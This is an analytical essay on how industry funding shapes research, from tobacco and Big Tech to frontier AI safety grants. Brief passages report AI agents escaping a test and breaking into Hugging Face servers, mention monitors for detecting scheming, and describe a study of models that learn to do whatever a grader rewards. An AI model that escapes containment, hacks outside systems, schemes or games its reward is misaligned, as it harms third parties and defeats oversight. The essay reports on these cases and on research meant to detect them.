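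A group that seeks agreement between Amazon and people who want to ban some kinds of AI will probably publish only what both can accept, so weak recommendations are not evidence of bad faith. They still suit the companies, because a company that prefers the current rules loses nothing when members fail to agree on stricter ones.

### Amazon and the National Science Foundation

Amazon accepted much stricter limits in its programme on fairness in AI with the US National Science Foundation (NSF), a government research funder. Each planned to spend about $10 million over three years, according to Nextgov's *How NSF and Amazon Are Collectively Tackling Artificial Intelligence-Based Bias* (2021). NSF's 2019 call for proposals set out the terms and offered six to nine grants of $750,000 to $1.25 million.

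| Matter | Terms |
|---|---|
| Choosing projects | NSF alone. Amazon could not observe the review or see proposals, and received only summary figures |
| Directing the research | Amazon's staff could advise researchers who asked, but not control the work |
| Reporting | Amazon could require reports, meetings and site visits, though researchers were not to share confidential information |
| Publication | Researchers had to publish all results promptly and acknowledge Amazon's support |
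| Inventions | NSF and Amazon each received a free licence to use them |
| Payment | Each project had separate agreements with NSF and Amazon |

Amazon had no part in choosing the scientists, so this arrangement was close to a firewall, and a better one than the cancelled drinking trial had. AIwire (2019) reported that some critics still worried technology companies had too much influence over the guidelines for fair AI.

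The programme's requirements help explain their concern. NSF and Amazon wanted AI systems that people would "readily" accept, and NSF wrote that the projects would "enable broadened acceptance of AI systems". The lead researcher on each project was expected to be an expert in computer science, and every project had to show "computational innovation". A sociologist who wanted to study whether an employer should screen job applicants by computer would have needed a computer scientist to lead the project and a new technique. Even if NSF's reviewers judged every proposal fairly, they might never have received one for that study.

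Amazon may not have been responsible for this, since NSF's computing directorate helped run the programme and would naturally favour computer science. The call also covered accountability and harmful bias, and a project that detected bias could have embarrassed Amazon. Amazon Science reported that NSF chose thirteen projects in a later round, on subjects including theoretical frameworks for algorithms and making speech recognition more accessible. Amazon sells speech recognition products, so it could benefit from that research even if the research exposed flaws in them.

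NSF's *Notice for Fairness in Artificial Intelligence in Collaboration with Amazon* states that its list of awards shows only the agency's share of each budget, so anyone who counts industry money from NSF's records could miss Amazon's contribution.

### Google's "sensitive topics" review

Google had more control over its own employees' papers than any company had over academics under these arrangements. Insurance Journal's *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists’ Research on ‘Sensitive Topics’* (2020), a Reuters report, describes a review that employees said began in June 2020. Researchers had to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before starting work on subjects such as facial analysis or categories of race and gender. The sensitive topics also included content recommendation systems and bias in Google's services.

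Reuters described company reviewers' involvement in three papers:

- **Recommendation systems:** A draft warned of disinformation, discrimination and political polarisation. A senior manager told its authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone", but added that they should not "hide from the real challenges". The authors removed every reference to Google's products. The published paper said such systems could promote accurate information and fairness.
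- **Translation:** Authors softened a reference to mistakes by Google Translate after company reviewers asked them to.
- **Leaks from training data:** Researchers had found that AI systems could reproduce personal data and copyrighted text from their training material. After more than 100 emails with reviewers, they removed a discussion of the legal risks, and Google published the finding itself.

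The instruction to strike a positive tone came from one manager's comments on one paper, although Abdalla and Abdalla write that Google gave it to "its scientists." The changes to that paper are more troubling. A company can reasonably check a paper for trade secrets or have a lawyer review its legal claims, but replacing a warning about disinformation with a statement that the same technology can promote accurate information changes what readers learn about the risk.

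Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, said its staff had published more than 200 papers on responsible AI in a year. Three altered papers are too few to show how Google treated the rest, though its rules applied to whole subjects. Margaret Mitchell, a senior scientist, said that blocking papers for reasons unrelated to their quality would lead to "a serious problem of censorship".

### Timnit Gebru's exit

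Mitchell co-led Google's AI ethics team with Timnit Gebru. Gebru left in December 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* reproduces Gebru's email to an internal mailing list and Dean's message to staff.

Gebru wrote that she had told the public relations and policy teams about the paper before she began writing, and had sent it to more than 30 researchers for comment. For two months those teams only asked for updates. Then she was called to a meeting at a few hours' notice and told to retract the paper. A manager could read her the objections from a confidential document, but she was not allowed to know who had written them. She sent a detailed response, which she said Google ignored.

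Dean said the authors shared the paper one day before the deadline, instead of the two weeks Google required for review, and submitted it without waiting for comments. Reviewers then concluded that it ignored research on making models more efficient and less biased. He said Gebru had threatened to leave unless Google met several conditions, including naming everyone consulted in the review. Google treated this as a resignation and accepted it.

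Gebru said Google had fired her. MIT Technology Review (2020) reported that she had asked to agree on her last day when she returned from holiday, but that Google cut off her email before then. More than 1,400 Google employees protested her exit.

Both sides agree that Gebru offered to leave under certain conditions, and that Google ended her employment sooner than she had proposed. How Google reviewed the paper matters more for the research than whether she resigned or was fired. Dean's scientific objections were ordinary, and authors usually address such objections by adding references or revising a claim. If the authors broke the two-week rule, Google had a reason to delay the paper, but that does not explain why it kept the reviewers' names from them. The paper came out in 2021 anyway. Four other Google employees had helped to write it, and they and their colleagues could see that they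 might lose their jobs if they pursued such a dispute.

### Counting funded professors

Abdalla and Abdalla searched the websites of computer science professors at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley to find out how many who worked on AI ethics had ever received awards or grants from any of 14 technology companies. They counted professors as working on AI ethics if they had published at least one paper on AI's ethics or social effects between January 2015 and April 2020.

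| Professors | Directly funded | Not funded | Unknown | Funded share of those known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All computer science | 77 | 72 | 118 | 52% |
| Working on AI | 48 | 35 | 52 | 58% |
| With an AI ethics paper | 19 | 14 | 16 | 58% |

The first row includes the professors in the third. Without them, 58 of 116 computer scientists with known funding (50%) had taken company money, compared with 58% of those in the third row. Chance could easily produce a gap this size in groups this small. Professors who had written about ethics were also no more likely to have direct funding than AI professors in general. The figures therefore give no sign that companies singled out ethics researchers, and they fit the simpler explanation that technology companies fund a lot of computer science.

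The share among all 49 professors with an ethics paper could be anywhere from 39%, if none of the 16 unknown cases had company money, to 71%, if all of them did. The known cases may also overstate the share, because a single award mentioned on a website is enough to classify someone as funded, while ruling out funding requires a reasonably complete CV. But some people classified as unfunded may have left awards off their CVs.

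The study's broadest count also includes graduate funding and any past job with one of the companies, even a student internship. By this measure, 32 of the 33 ethics professors with known histories have ties. So does Mohamed Abdalla, one of the study's authors, who discloses that he once interned at Google. The 2026 count of ties among social media researchers went back only a few years.

*The Grey Hoodie Project* concludes from the 58% figure that technology companies can influence what most AI ethics professors work on. This claim goes further than the data support, because the study does not examine whether funded professors chose different questions or reached different conclusions, and so cannot measure the effect of funding. A professor counted as funded might have won a grant for chip design ten years before writing any paper on fairness. The study also leaves out the philosophers,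 lawyers and sociologists who write about AI.

The counts support the narrower claim that many of the computer scientists a government might ask for advice have a conflict of interest. The study also found such conflicts outside university departments. Of 17 opinion articles on AI's social effects in *Nature* and *Science*, ten had an author with past financial ties to the companies. At NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, all but one of the ethics workshops between 2015 and 2019 had an organiser with a current or recent company affiliation. The exception was a workshop on finance that featured the heads of AI at four big banks.

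### Tobacco and the companies' own critics

Abdalla and Abdalla acknowledge the limits of their comparison. They do not claim that technology companies intend to distort research, because no lawsuit has released documents like those from the tobacco industry. They accept that most people think technology companies have done more good than harm, and that it is much easier to point to a death from smoking than to show how an algorithm damages democracy. They also note that researchers may be unable to study a company's systems without its help, and that four elite departments cannot represent all academics.

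"The Grey Hoodie Project" compares Big Tech to Big Tobacco partly to provoke a "negative gut reaction", because colleagues who read early drafts could not see how funding might sway their work. The comparison may have got people's attention, but disgust at cigarette makers is not evidence about Google. The paper makes a better argument from Google's own conduct. When a campaign group published a report in 2017 on academics funded by Google, the company dismissed it by pointing out that Oracle, a rival, funded the group. By that reasoning, Google's funding is a reason to look carefully at the research it sponsors.

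Defenders of company funding can reply that company employees produced some of the sharpest criticism of AI, including Gebru and her four Google co-authors. While working at Microsoft in 2018, Gebru co-wrote a study which found that commercial facial analysis software, including Microsoft's, misclassified dark-skinned women up to 35% of the time but made almost no mistakes with white men. Defenders can argue that companies that wanted only flattering research would probably not have hired her.

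This is good evidence against the claim that company money always silences researchers. It is weaker evidence against the charge that companies keep research focused on technical problems, because a company can fix an error rate and sell a better product. In a later paper, Gebru questioned whether the benefits of language models justified their drawbacks, which is harder for a company that depends on them to accept.

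## Which safeguards have worked, and against what

Many of the arrangements that went wrong had safeguards. The Council for Tobacco Research had a board of independent scientists, and the cancelled drinking trial had a public protocol and received the alcohol companies' money through a foundation. These safeguards did some of what people expected. But each one applies at one stage of the research, and a company with influence at an earlier stage can avoid it without breaking a rule.

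### Disclosure

Disclosure means telling readers who paid for a study and what other ties its authors have. It gives readers a reason to examine the study more closely, but it does nothing about research that was never done because nobody funded it.

Authors also have to comply with disclosure rules. Meta's research blog names more than a thousand recipients of the company's awards or fellowships. Bak-Coleman and colleagues searched a database of scholarly work and found only 472 publications by independent academics that acknowledged Meta funding. This comparison is rough, since some recipients may have published nothing and others several papers. The team also found papers whose authors disclosed company funding but declared no competing interests. It suspects that most of these authors simply think their ties are irrelevant.

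Experiments on how readers respond to funding disclosures have given mixed results. In *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures* (2012), Kesselheim and colleagues sent American doctors summaries of invented drug trials. The doctors were less willing to prescribe a drug if the summary named a company as the funder than if it named the National Institutes of Health. But they marked down rigorous trials as well as weak ones, so disclosure made them more suspicious without helping them tell which trials deserved it. In a trial at a medical journal, John and colleagues (2019) showed authors' disclosures to only some peer reviewers, and the two groups rated the manuscripts about the same.

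Disclosure may even make bias worse. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore tested this in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005) by asking people to guess the value of coins in a jar, with help from an adviser who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more if the guess was too high. Those who had to disclose this recommended higher values than those who didn't have to, and the guessers didn't discount the advice enough to compensate. The advisers may have felt that a warning entitled them to exaggerate, or they may have exaggerated because they expected the guessers to discount their advice. The result may not apply to scientists writing papers, who have reviewers and a reputation to worry about. Gilmore and colleagues take seriously the possibility that disclosure worsens bias, but still want a public database of authors' and editors' interests, because readers can't take undisclosed ties into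 account.

### Registration

Researchers register a study by putting their question, methods and main outcome on a public record before they have the results. Outsiders can then check whether the published paper answers the original question, and count the studies that were never published. Oostrom was able to use a registry to estimate how many antidepressant trials went unpublished.

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined large heart trials funded by the US government. Seventeen of the 30 trials published before 2000 reported a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with two of the 25 published later, when researchers had to register their trials. Better routine care may also have made new treatments harder to distinguish from old ones. But the large drop suggests that researchers without a commercial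 sponsor had also been choosing outcomes that made their results look better.

Registration does not stop design bias. The drinking trial's planners publicly left heart failure out of their main outcome. A plan also constrains researchers only if they follow it, and one paper from the 2020 Facebook election project listed about three dozen departures from its registered plan. Listing them was honest, but readers have to judge each one.

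Journals that publish research on technology seldom require registration. Bak-Coleman and colleagues worry that stricter rules could disadvantage academics who work without a platform's help, because they often reanalyse old data, which some advocates consider unsuitable for registration. They suggest that governments could at least make companies disclose what experiments they run on their users, even if the results stay private. Under such a rule, the public would have known that Project Mercury existed.

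### Sequestration

Sequestration means ending or severely limiting financial ties between an industry and those who study it. It has gone furthest with tobacco. Article 5.3 of the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty requires member governments to protect their health policies from the industry. The guidelines for that article describe a "fundamental and irreconcilable conflict" between the industry's interests and public health policy, and call for governments to reject partnerships and voluntary agreements with the industry.

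Britain's first voluntary agreement with tobacco companies, in 1972, put "health hints" on cigarette packs that included advice to "leave a long stub". Gilmore and colleagues credit much of the later progress to governments' recognition of the conflict of interest. The timing only partly supports them, because a European directive made health warnings compulsory in Britain in 1991, five years before negotiations for the tobacco control treaty began.

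The article covers policymaking, not research grants. Universities and journals that refuse tobacco money have mostly chosen to do so themselves. *How research institutions are protecting themselves from the tobacco industry's fake science* (2025) identified 44 journals and universities with relevant policies. Of the 23 universities, 18 banned the money outright, while others allowed exceptions in some disciplines. The sample came from a web search for such policies, so it doesn't show how common these bans are.

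Companies can get round a ban by paying through someone else. The ban on recreating the Council for Tobacco Research did not cover Philip Morris International, which had not been a party to the litigation, so it could set up the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World. Researchers at the University of Bath and the campaign group Corporate Accountability examined three cases in which the foundation or its grantees tried to publish in scientific journals while obscuring the link to tobacco. Some of the people who failed to disclose their ties were editors or peer reviewers, and some journals did not apply their own bans.

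Refusing industry money also has drawbacks. Scientists have to find funding elsewhere, and those who cut all ties with Meta may also lose access to its data. This is why Bak-Coleman and colleagues, who are among the sharpest critics of technology companies' influence, do not want a complete separation. Sequestration also leaves in-house research untouched, so companies may end up knowing even more than outsiders about their products' harms.

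### Europe's legal right to platform data

The European Union's Digital Services Act limits companies' control over who can study them. It applies to platforms and search engines with more than 45 million users in the EU, and gives researchers two routes to company data. Under Article 40(12), researchers ask the company for data that is already public. Under Article 40(4), they apply to a national regulator for data that is not public, such as records of how a platform moderates posts. The regulator can order the company to provide this data, so the company no longer chooses which researchers get it.

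Researchers who want access must be independent from commercial interests, disclose their funding and show that they can protect the data, according to the European Commission's *FAQs* (2025). They can study only "systemic risks" to the EU, such as harm to elections or children. *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, from the Irish regulator Coimisiún na Meán, adds that they must first consider whether public data would be enough. The Irish regulator decides most applications because most of the big platforms have their European base in Ireland.

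In *If at first you don't succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe one of the first applications. Their team applied for TikTok data on 28 October 2025, the day the official portal opened, to study how paid influencers and live streams had spread political content in Romania's 2024 presidential election. The Irish regulator rejected the application in February 2026 on five of seven criteria. The applicants had failed to prove that they were university researchers because they sent documents in the wrong language. The regulator also found their data security plans inadequate, although the plans resembled those in their successful grant applications.

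The applicants mostly blame themselves. They applied before the regulators had published much guidance, partly to test the system, and treated a legal procedure like a grant application. They now advise others to involve their university's lawyers and data security staff from the start. The advice is sensible, but a small university may have few such staff to spare, and its researchers would have to apply separately for each platform they wanted to compare.

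Regulators had received 49 applications from researchers for data access by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). They had still approved none in mid-September, according to a conference talk by the researcher Katrin Weller cited in Bruns's *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2026). The Irish law firm Matheson expected the first formal order to a platform before long in its guide *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act* (2026).

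Researchers also have to know what data to ask for, which was a problem in the 2020 election project. The EU requires platforms to publish catalogues of their data. The rules, published on EUR-Lex, don't require the catalogues to be exhaustive, but they allow researchers to ask for data that isn't listed. Bruns reports that the catalogues so far are superficial.

The law has had more effect on public data. The Commission has opened several cases and fined X, though platforms still disagree about what counts as public. Researchers outside the EU have less to rely on. *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data* (Gardener, 2026) reports that a British taskforce concluded researchers still face significant barriers.

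The EU law will soon apply to one AI product, ChatGPT, which has until the end of December 2026 to comply, according to Telecompaper's *ChatGPT, Roblox, Reddit designated under EU's Digital Services Act*. ChatGPT counts as a search engine because the law has no category for AI systems. Law360's *ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox ID'd For Extra EU Digital Safeguards* puts total designations at 28.

### The Health Effects Institute

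The main example of an industry funding trusted research into its own harms comes from air pollution. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and carmakers set up the Health Effects Institute in 1980 to study how vehicle emissions affect health. By 1986 the EPA and 24 makers of cars and engines were funding it jointly, according to *Air Quality Standards* (1986), a review by Congress's audit office, the GAO.

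The institute comes close to a firewall. HigherGov, a site that tracks US government awards, describes the procedure. The institute consults the EPA, companies and others on what its five-year plan should cover. A research committee then invites proposals, has outside experts assess them and chooses which to fund. The board of directors approves the choice after checking how the committee made it. When a study ends, a separate committee reviews the report and writes a commentary on its strengths and weaknesses. The institute publishes a report on every study it funds, with the commentary.

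Its best-known project grew out of a political fight over two air pollution studies. In 1993 Harvard researchers reported on 8,111 adults in six American cities, followed for well over a decade. After adjusting for smoking and other differences, they found that the death rate was 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted. This study and a larger one using American Cancer Society data became the scientific basis for the EPA's 1997 limits on fine particles. Industry groups and some lawmakers questioned both studies and wanted the data, but Harvard had promised its participants confidentiality.

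The institute arranged for new investigators, led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa, to examine the data in confidence. They first checked samples of the records against original questionnaires and death certificates, and repeated the analysis. Then they tested whether the result held under other methods. In 2000 they reported a difference between the cities of 28%, almost the same as before. They also found complications, including a stronger link among less educated people, and an association between deaths and sulphur dioxide in the Cancer Society data.

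The Health Effects Institute's *HEI Annual Report 2025* calls this a confirmation of the original findings, which is fair. Reanalysis can't correct flaws in how researchers collected their data, but critics had mainly questioned whether the studies were reliable, and an institute that carmakers helped fund had now checked them.

Other results have also been awkward for sponsors. A 2010 review for the institute found strong evidence that traffic pollution makes children's asthma worse. A study it published in 2025 concluded that national limits on exhaust emissions had probably reduced harm to newborns. But the institute does not always find against industry. Another 2025 study, of oil and gas sites in Colorado, suggested that the state's existing 2,000-foot buffer helps keep nearby residents' exposure below levels of concern.

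### What made the institute work?

Independent reviewers can't fully explain the Health Effects Institute's success. The Council for Tobacco Research also had them, as did the Center for Indoor Air Research for most of its projects, yet those projects mostly dealt with pollutants other than tobacco smoke. Tobacco companies funded both bodies, and no sponsor had an interest in having cigarettes studied. The Health Effects Institute is funded by both carmakers and the EPA, which regulates them, so the EPA could object if carmakers tried to fill the institute's five-year plan with research on an unrelated topic such as pollen.

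Joint funding probably also made the results harder to dismiss. After years of funding the institute together, neither carmakers nor the regulator can easily accuse it of favoring the other. The separate review committee also helps, because the people who chose a study don't make the final judgment of its quality.

Some of the success depended on the subject. Scientists can measure the air in a street without asking a car company, so industry control over access was a smaller problem. Access did matter in the reanalysis, but a university held the data and agreed to share it, which the institute had no power to require. Because one institution combined all these features, it is impossible to say how well any of them would work alone.

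The Health Effects Institute's *HEI Sponsors* says that funding is typically balanced between the EPA and vehicle makers, but it appears less balanced in the accounts for the year to June 2025.

| | Year to June 2024 | Year to June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| EPA grants for the air pollution programme | $4.3 million | $2.2 million |
| Industry contributions | $5.3 million | $5.3 million |
| EPA contracts for energy research | $2.4 million | $5.1 million |
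| Total income | $13.0 million | $13.3 million |
| Total spending | $15.2 million | $15.7 million |
| Net assets at the end of the year | $8.4 million | $5.9 million |

Excluding the energy contracts, industry's share of the two sponsors' combined funding rose from 55% to 70%. With them included, the EPA still gave more than industry. In September 2025 the agency awarded the institute another $15 million over five years, an average of $3 million a year. That is more than the latest grants but less than those of the year before.

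The government's share of the funding may not be secure. E&E News' *EPA research cuts stoke fears over scientific independence* reports that the EPA cancelled many university grants partway through in 2025, including one on heat, air pollution and children's health. The arrangement also works only while the two sponsors want different things, and a government can move closer to the industry it regulates. The EPA's stated goals for the new award include protecting American car industry jobs, though this may be standard wording.

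### Would a levy do the same?

Gilmore and colleagues propose taxing harmful industries and having an independent body spend the money on research. Some governments already do something similar. Italy has charged drug companies 5% of what they spend promoting drugs to doctors and used the money for independent trials. California has funded tobacco research with a cigarette tax that voters approved in 1988.

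Even a small levy could pay for a lot of research. Bak-Coleman and colleagues report that Meta spent $43.8 billion on research and development in 2024, while US federal grants for misinformation research totaled $267 million over the four years of the Biden administration. A 0.15% levy on Meta's research and development spending would raise about $66 million a year, roughly the yearly average of those grants.

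Under a levy, studies would be chosen independently, as at the institute, but a company could not withdraw its money after an unwelcome result, as brewers could have done during the drinking trial. It would also get less credit for paying a tax than for making a gift. Politicians could still interfere. In the 1990s, California's legislature moved some of the tobacco research and education money to medical care, until courts stopped it.

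But a levy would not create the trust that joint sponsorship does, since a company forced to pay has a motive to attack the results. The body could let industry help set its priorities, as the institute does, but industry might then steer them. It would also need to avoid rewarding researchers merely for being productive, which can add to the bias if company money made them productive. Money alone would not give its researchers access to Meta's records, so for social media, a levy would have to come with a right to data that works better than the EU's has so far.

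The table assumes that people follow the rules, which several of these cases show is optimistic.

| Safeguard | Distraction research | Design bias | Industrial selection | Selective publication | Access control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Little effect | Alerts readers to look for it | Little effect | No effect | No effect |
| Registration | No effect | Makes the design public but does not improve it | No effect | Reduces it and exposes missing studies | No effect |
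| Sequestration | Stops outside grants, unless the money is hidden | Stops sponsors shaping outside studies | Stops it, unless the money is hidden | Does not reach in-house research | May make it worse |
| Firewall with opposed sponsors | Reduces it | Keeps sponsors out of the design | Reduces it | Stops it for the studies funded | No effect |
| Independently spent levy | Reduces it by funding neglected questions | Keeps companies out of the design | Reduces it, if grants do not reward company-funded output | Stops it, if publication is compulsory | No effect |
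| Legal right to data | Lets outsiders study neglected questions | Lets outsiders try other designs | Weakens the advantage of researchers with company ties | Lets outsiders check companies' claims | Designed to stop it, but had opened no non-public data by mid-September 2026 |

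## How frontier AI developers pay for outside safety research

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build the most capable general-purpose AI models. They employ their own safety researchers and also support outsiders who study how AI might do serious harm, either because someone misuses it or because it acts against its users' wishes. This support consists of cash, free use of the companies' models, joint papers with their staff, and gifts from people and foundations that own shares in the companies.

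### Where the money comes from

| Channel | Example | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled fund | AI Safety Fund, paid for by four developers and several philanthropic donors | More than $10 million since 2023 |
| Grant to a government-run fund | OpenAI's gift to the UK's Alignment Project | $7.5 million |
| Joint call for proposals | Google DeepMind with Schmidt Sciences and others | Up to $10 million from all the funders together |
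| Free use of a company's service | Thinking Machines Lab's credits | Up to $50,000 a grant |
| Foundation that owns part of a developer | OpenAI Foundation | About $250 million expected in 2026 |
| Private philanthropy | Coefficient Giving | About $1 billion expected in 2026 |
| Government grants | AI Forge, run by two US research agencies | About $1.5 million an award |

The best overall figures come from Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), which is current as of 1 November. Manifund is itself a funder, and it calls many of its numbers best guesses. Its estimates for 13 funders total about $1.85 billion for 2026, but some money is counted more than once because some funders give to others. More than half of the total comes from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which is funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Its $1 billion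 covers catastrophic risks in general, not just AI, and many of the 13 funders also pay for training, events and policy work.

Developers' direct gifts are small compared with Coefficient's. According to Epoch AI's *Funders*, Coefficient gave $22.7 million to a single research group in October 2026. That is about three times OpenAI's gift to the Alignment Project.

The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, gave nothing to AI safety in 2025, but Manifund expects it to be the field's second-largest funder in 2026. In June the foundation said it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", which includes model safety and defences against biological and cyber attacks. By November it had not published a list of recipients, so outsiders could not check which questions it was paying people to study.

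OpenAI's gift to the Alignment Project came with more protection against funder influence. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, runs this fund of over £27 million, about a fifth of which came from OpenAI. Other backers include public bodies in Canada and Australia as well as Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. OpenAI says in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its money does not influence the selection process and pays for more projects that experts have already vetted. That keeps OpenAI almost entirely out of grant decisions, at least for one round.

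Credits and model access give a company more influence than cash does. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers credits for safety research on models that anyone can download, but researchers can spend them only on Tinker, the company's own service. OpenAI acknowledges that outsiders often struggle to do work that needs frontier models and a lot of computing power. A philanthropist can pay for the computing power, but only the developer can grant access to an unreleased model.

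AI developers fund fellowships, and so do people who want to keep research outside those companies. The Next Web reports that Anthropic has committed $150 million to place 1,000 fellows in non-profits, though the money is not specifically for safety research. A non-profit policy manager interviewed for *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) pays for student fellowships to keep research on human participants in universities. The manager worried that developers have "business incentives to give impression that the models they are producing are extremely robust".

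### The AI Safety Fund

The AI Safety Fund began in October 2023 with money from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, the founding members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The Forum's *AI Safety Fund* also names four philanthropic donors: Schmidt Sciences, the Packard and McGovern foundations, and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. The Forum gives only the total, so readers cannot tell how much came from the companies.

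A non-profit, the Meridian Institute, ran the fund at first, and an earlier version of the Frontier Model Forum's page described the fund as "administered independently" by Meridian Prime. In June 2025 the Institute announced that it was closing, and the Forum took over. The change seems to have been unplanned, but it put the sponsors' own organisation in charge of grants for research on their products.

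The handover came in the middle of a funding round. Researchers had to apply by January 2025, while Meridian was in charge, and the Forum announced the winners that December. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, 11 projects chosen from more than 100 proposals shared over $5 million, an average of more than $450,000 each. The announcement calls the review rigorous but does not identify the reviewers or say whether they chose the projects before the handover.

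Several of the projects look for dangers in the kind of product the sponsors sell:

- **Apollo Research** is building monitors to detect scheming, which means an AI secretly pursuing aims its users would not accept.
- **The University of Illinois** is testing the cybersecurity risks of AI agents that can operate a computer.
- **SecureBio** is testing whether AI agents can carry out tasks that could enable large-scale harm.

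The fund had asked for proposals on biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI agents and synthetic content. None of the 11 titles mentions lost jobs, children who use chatbots or whether companies release models too quickly. A researcher with a good project on one of those last three subjects had little reason to apply.

The grants may matter less to recipients than the sponsors' prominence suggests. FAR.AI, another of the 11, had more than $30 million in commitments from several funders in 2025, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). The round's average grant would be about 1.5% of that. A smaller group might depend on its grant much more.

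The fund's remaining money will go to "narrowly-scoped research projects" on urgent problems. Manifund found no new grantees in 2026 and thinks the fund is winding down. Tallinn alone is funding $34.1 million in grants this year through his Survival and Flourishing Fund, more than three times the $10 million the developers and their partners originally announced.

### Donors with a stake in the developers

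Philanthropic money is not always independent of the industry. The most detailed account of donors' ties is an unsigned newsletter article from 2026, itbb's *Who Funds the Watchdogs*. Its financial totals are unreliable, but the ties it describes are mostly public. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021. He is also the main funder of SaferAI, which rates developers' safety practices and has an Anthropic researcher on its advisory board. SaferAI has consistently ranked Anthropic first, but it has lowered the company's score three times. Anthropic may have the best practices of the companies rated, so the ranking is not evidence of bias.

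Manifund lists speed limits on AI, liability laws and off-switches among Tallinn's priorities. All of these could cost developers money, so his other giving does not seem intended to protect his shares.

Coefficient has a personal tie to Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. The newsletter found no evidence that his job had influenced Coefficient's grants, but it also found nothing that would prevent such influence.

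In October 2026 Coefficient addressed part of the problem by announcing that it and Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation would, by default, give their shares in the AI companies they invest in to a charity that buys mosquito nets (Against Malaria Foundation, *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments*, 2026). This removes Coefficient's direct gain if those companies do well. A weaker interest remains, because Coefficient has supported the charity for 15 years and presumably wants it to have more money. The policy also does not cover shares that Coefficient's donors own personally.

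Those holdings could soon produce a lot of philanthropic money. Anthropic is committing 5% of its shares to a public benefit fund, according to Reuters' *Factbox-Anthropic's public benefit fund and how it compares* (2026). Its seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, as KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* cites an estimate that the share listings of Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. Most of that will probably go to causes other than safety research, but even 1% would be twice what Manifund's 13 funders expect to give in 2026. Semafor also describes Coefficient as a favourite of Anthropic's executives, so money from the company's shares may increasingly reach researchers through Coefficient, which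 owns no Anthropic shares itself.

This creates a risk regardless of anyone's intentions. Austin Chen, Manifund's founder, suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz have much of their wealth in AI. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asks what would happen to safety funding if developers lost 80% of their value. Researchers could lose their grants in such a crash even if their work was good, and a donor who fears a crash has a financial reason to hope that AI companies prosper.

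Some funders avoid these ties. The Astralis Foundation, which aimed to give about $100 million in 2026, refuses money from major AI companies and their employees. The German investor Jan Beckers has committed €50 million over three to seven years through a separate fund. The Next Web therefore exaggerates when it traces safety money to "the same handful of companies", although the largest sums can increasingly be traced to them.

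### OpenAI's economists and safety researchers

The clearest complaint about suppressed findings concerns OpenAI's in-house research on jobs. In December 2025 *WIRED* reported that OpenAI had become more guarded about publishing research on AI's possible harm to the economy (excerpted in beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company’s Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*). The magazine's four anonymous sources said this had contributed to the departure of at least two employees, including Tom Cunningham, an economist who left that September. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* reports that his farewell message described a conflict between doing serious research and acting as the company's "de facto advocacy arm". Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* reports that he now works at METR, a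 non-profit that tests AI models.

OpenAI replied that it had only expanded the team's scope. Both accounts could be true, since a team can take on more subjects while its managers become more cautious about one of them. The allegation would be much stronger if someone had produced a finished paper that OpenAI refused to release.

Four months later, OpenAI published *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026), which covers 921 occupations and 148 million American jobs. According to National Review's *A More Nuanced Analysis of AI's Effect on Jobs*, the study puts 18% of jobs at high near-term risk from AI, which would be about 27 million. In its summary, OpenAI stresses that AI can perform many of a job's tasks without eliminating the job, and the company filed the study under "Global Affairs" rather than research. OpenAI was willing to publish this alarming number, but that doesn't show whether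 it has held back others.

A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 concerned what staff may tell outside investigators. In July, the company had revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. It brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. OpenAI then fired three safety researchers (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). One of them, Tomek Korbak, said the company told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job.

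OpenAI said the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It gave few details, so outsiders cannot judge who is right. METR's report had already come out, which is evidence that OpenAI did not suppress that investigation. But the researchers warned that the dismissals had discouraged colleagues from speaking freely, and outside investigators who rely on a company's employees for information will learn less if those employees are afraid to talk.

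### Unfavourable findings that developers published

Developers have also co-published findings that make their products look bad. In July 2026 Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, published *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. It examines reinforcement learning, a standard training method in which a grader scores a model's answers and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A model trained this way might learn to do what its users want, or to do whatever the grader rewards. Ordinary tests often cannot distinguish the two, because both usually lead to the same answer.

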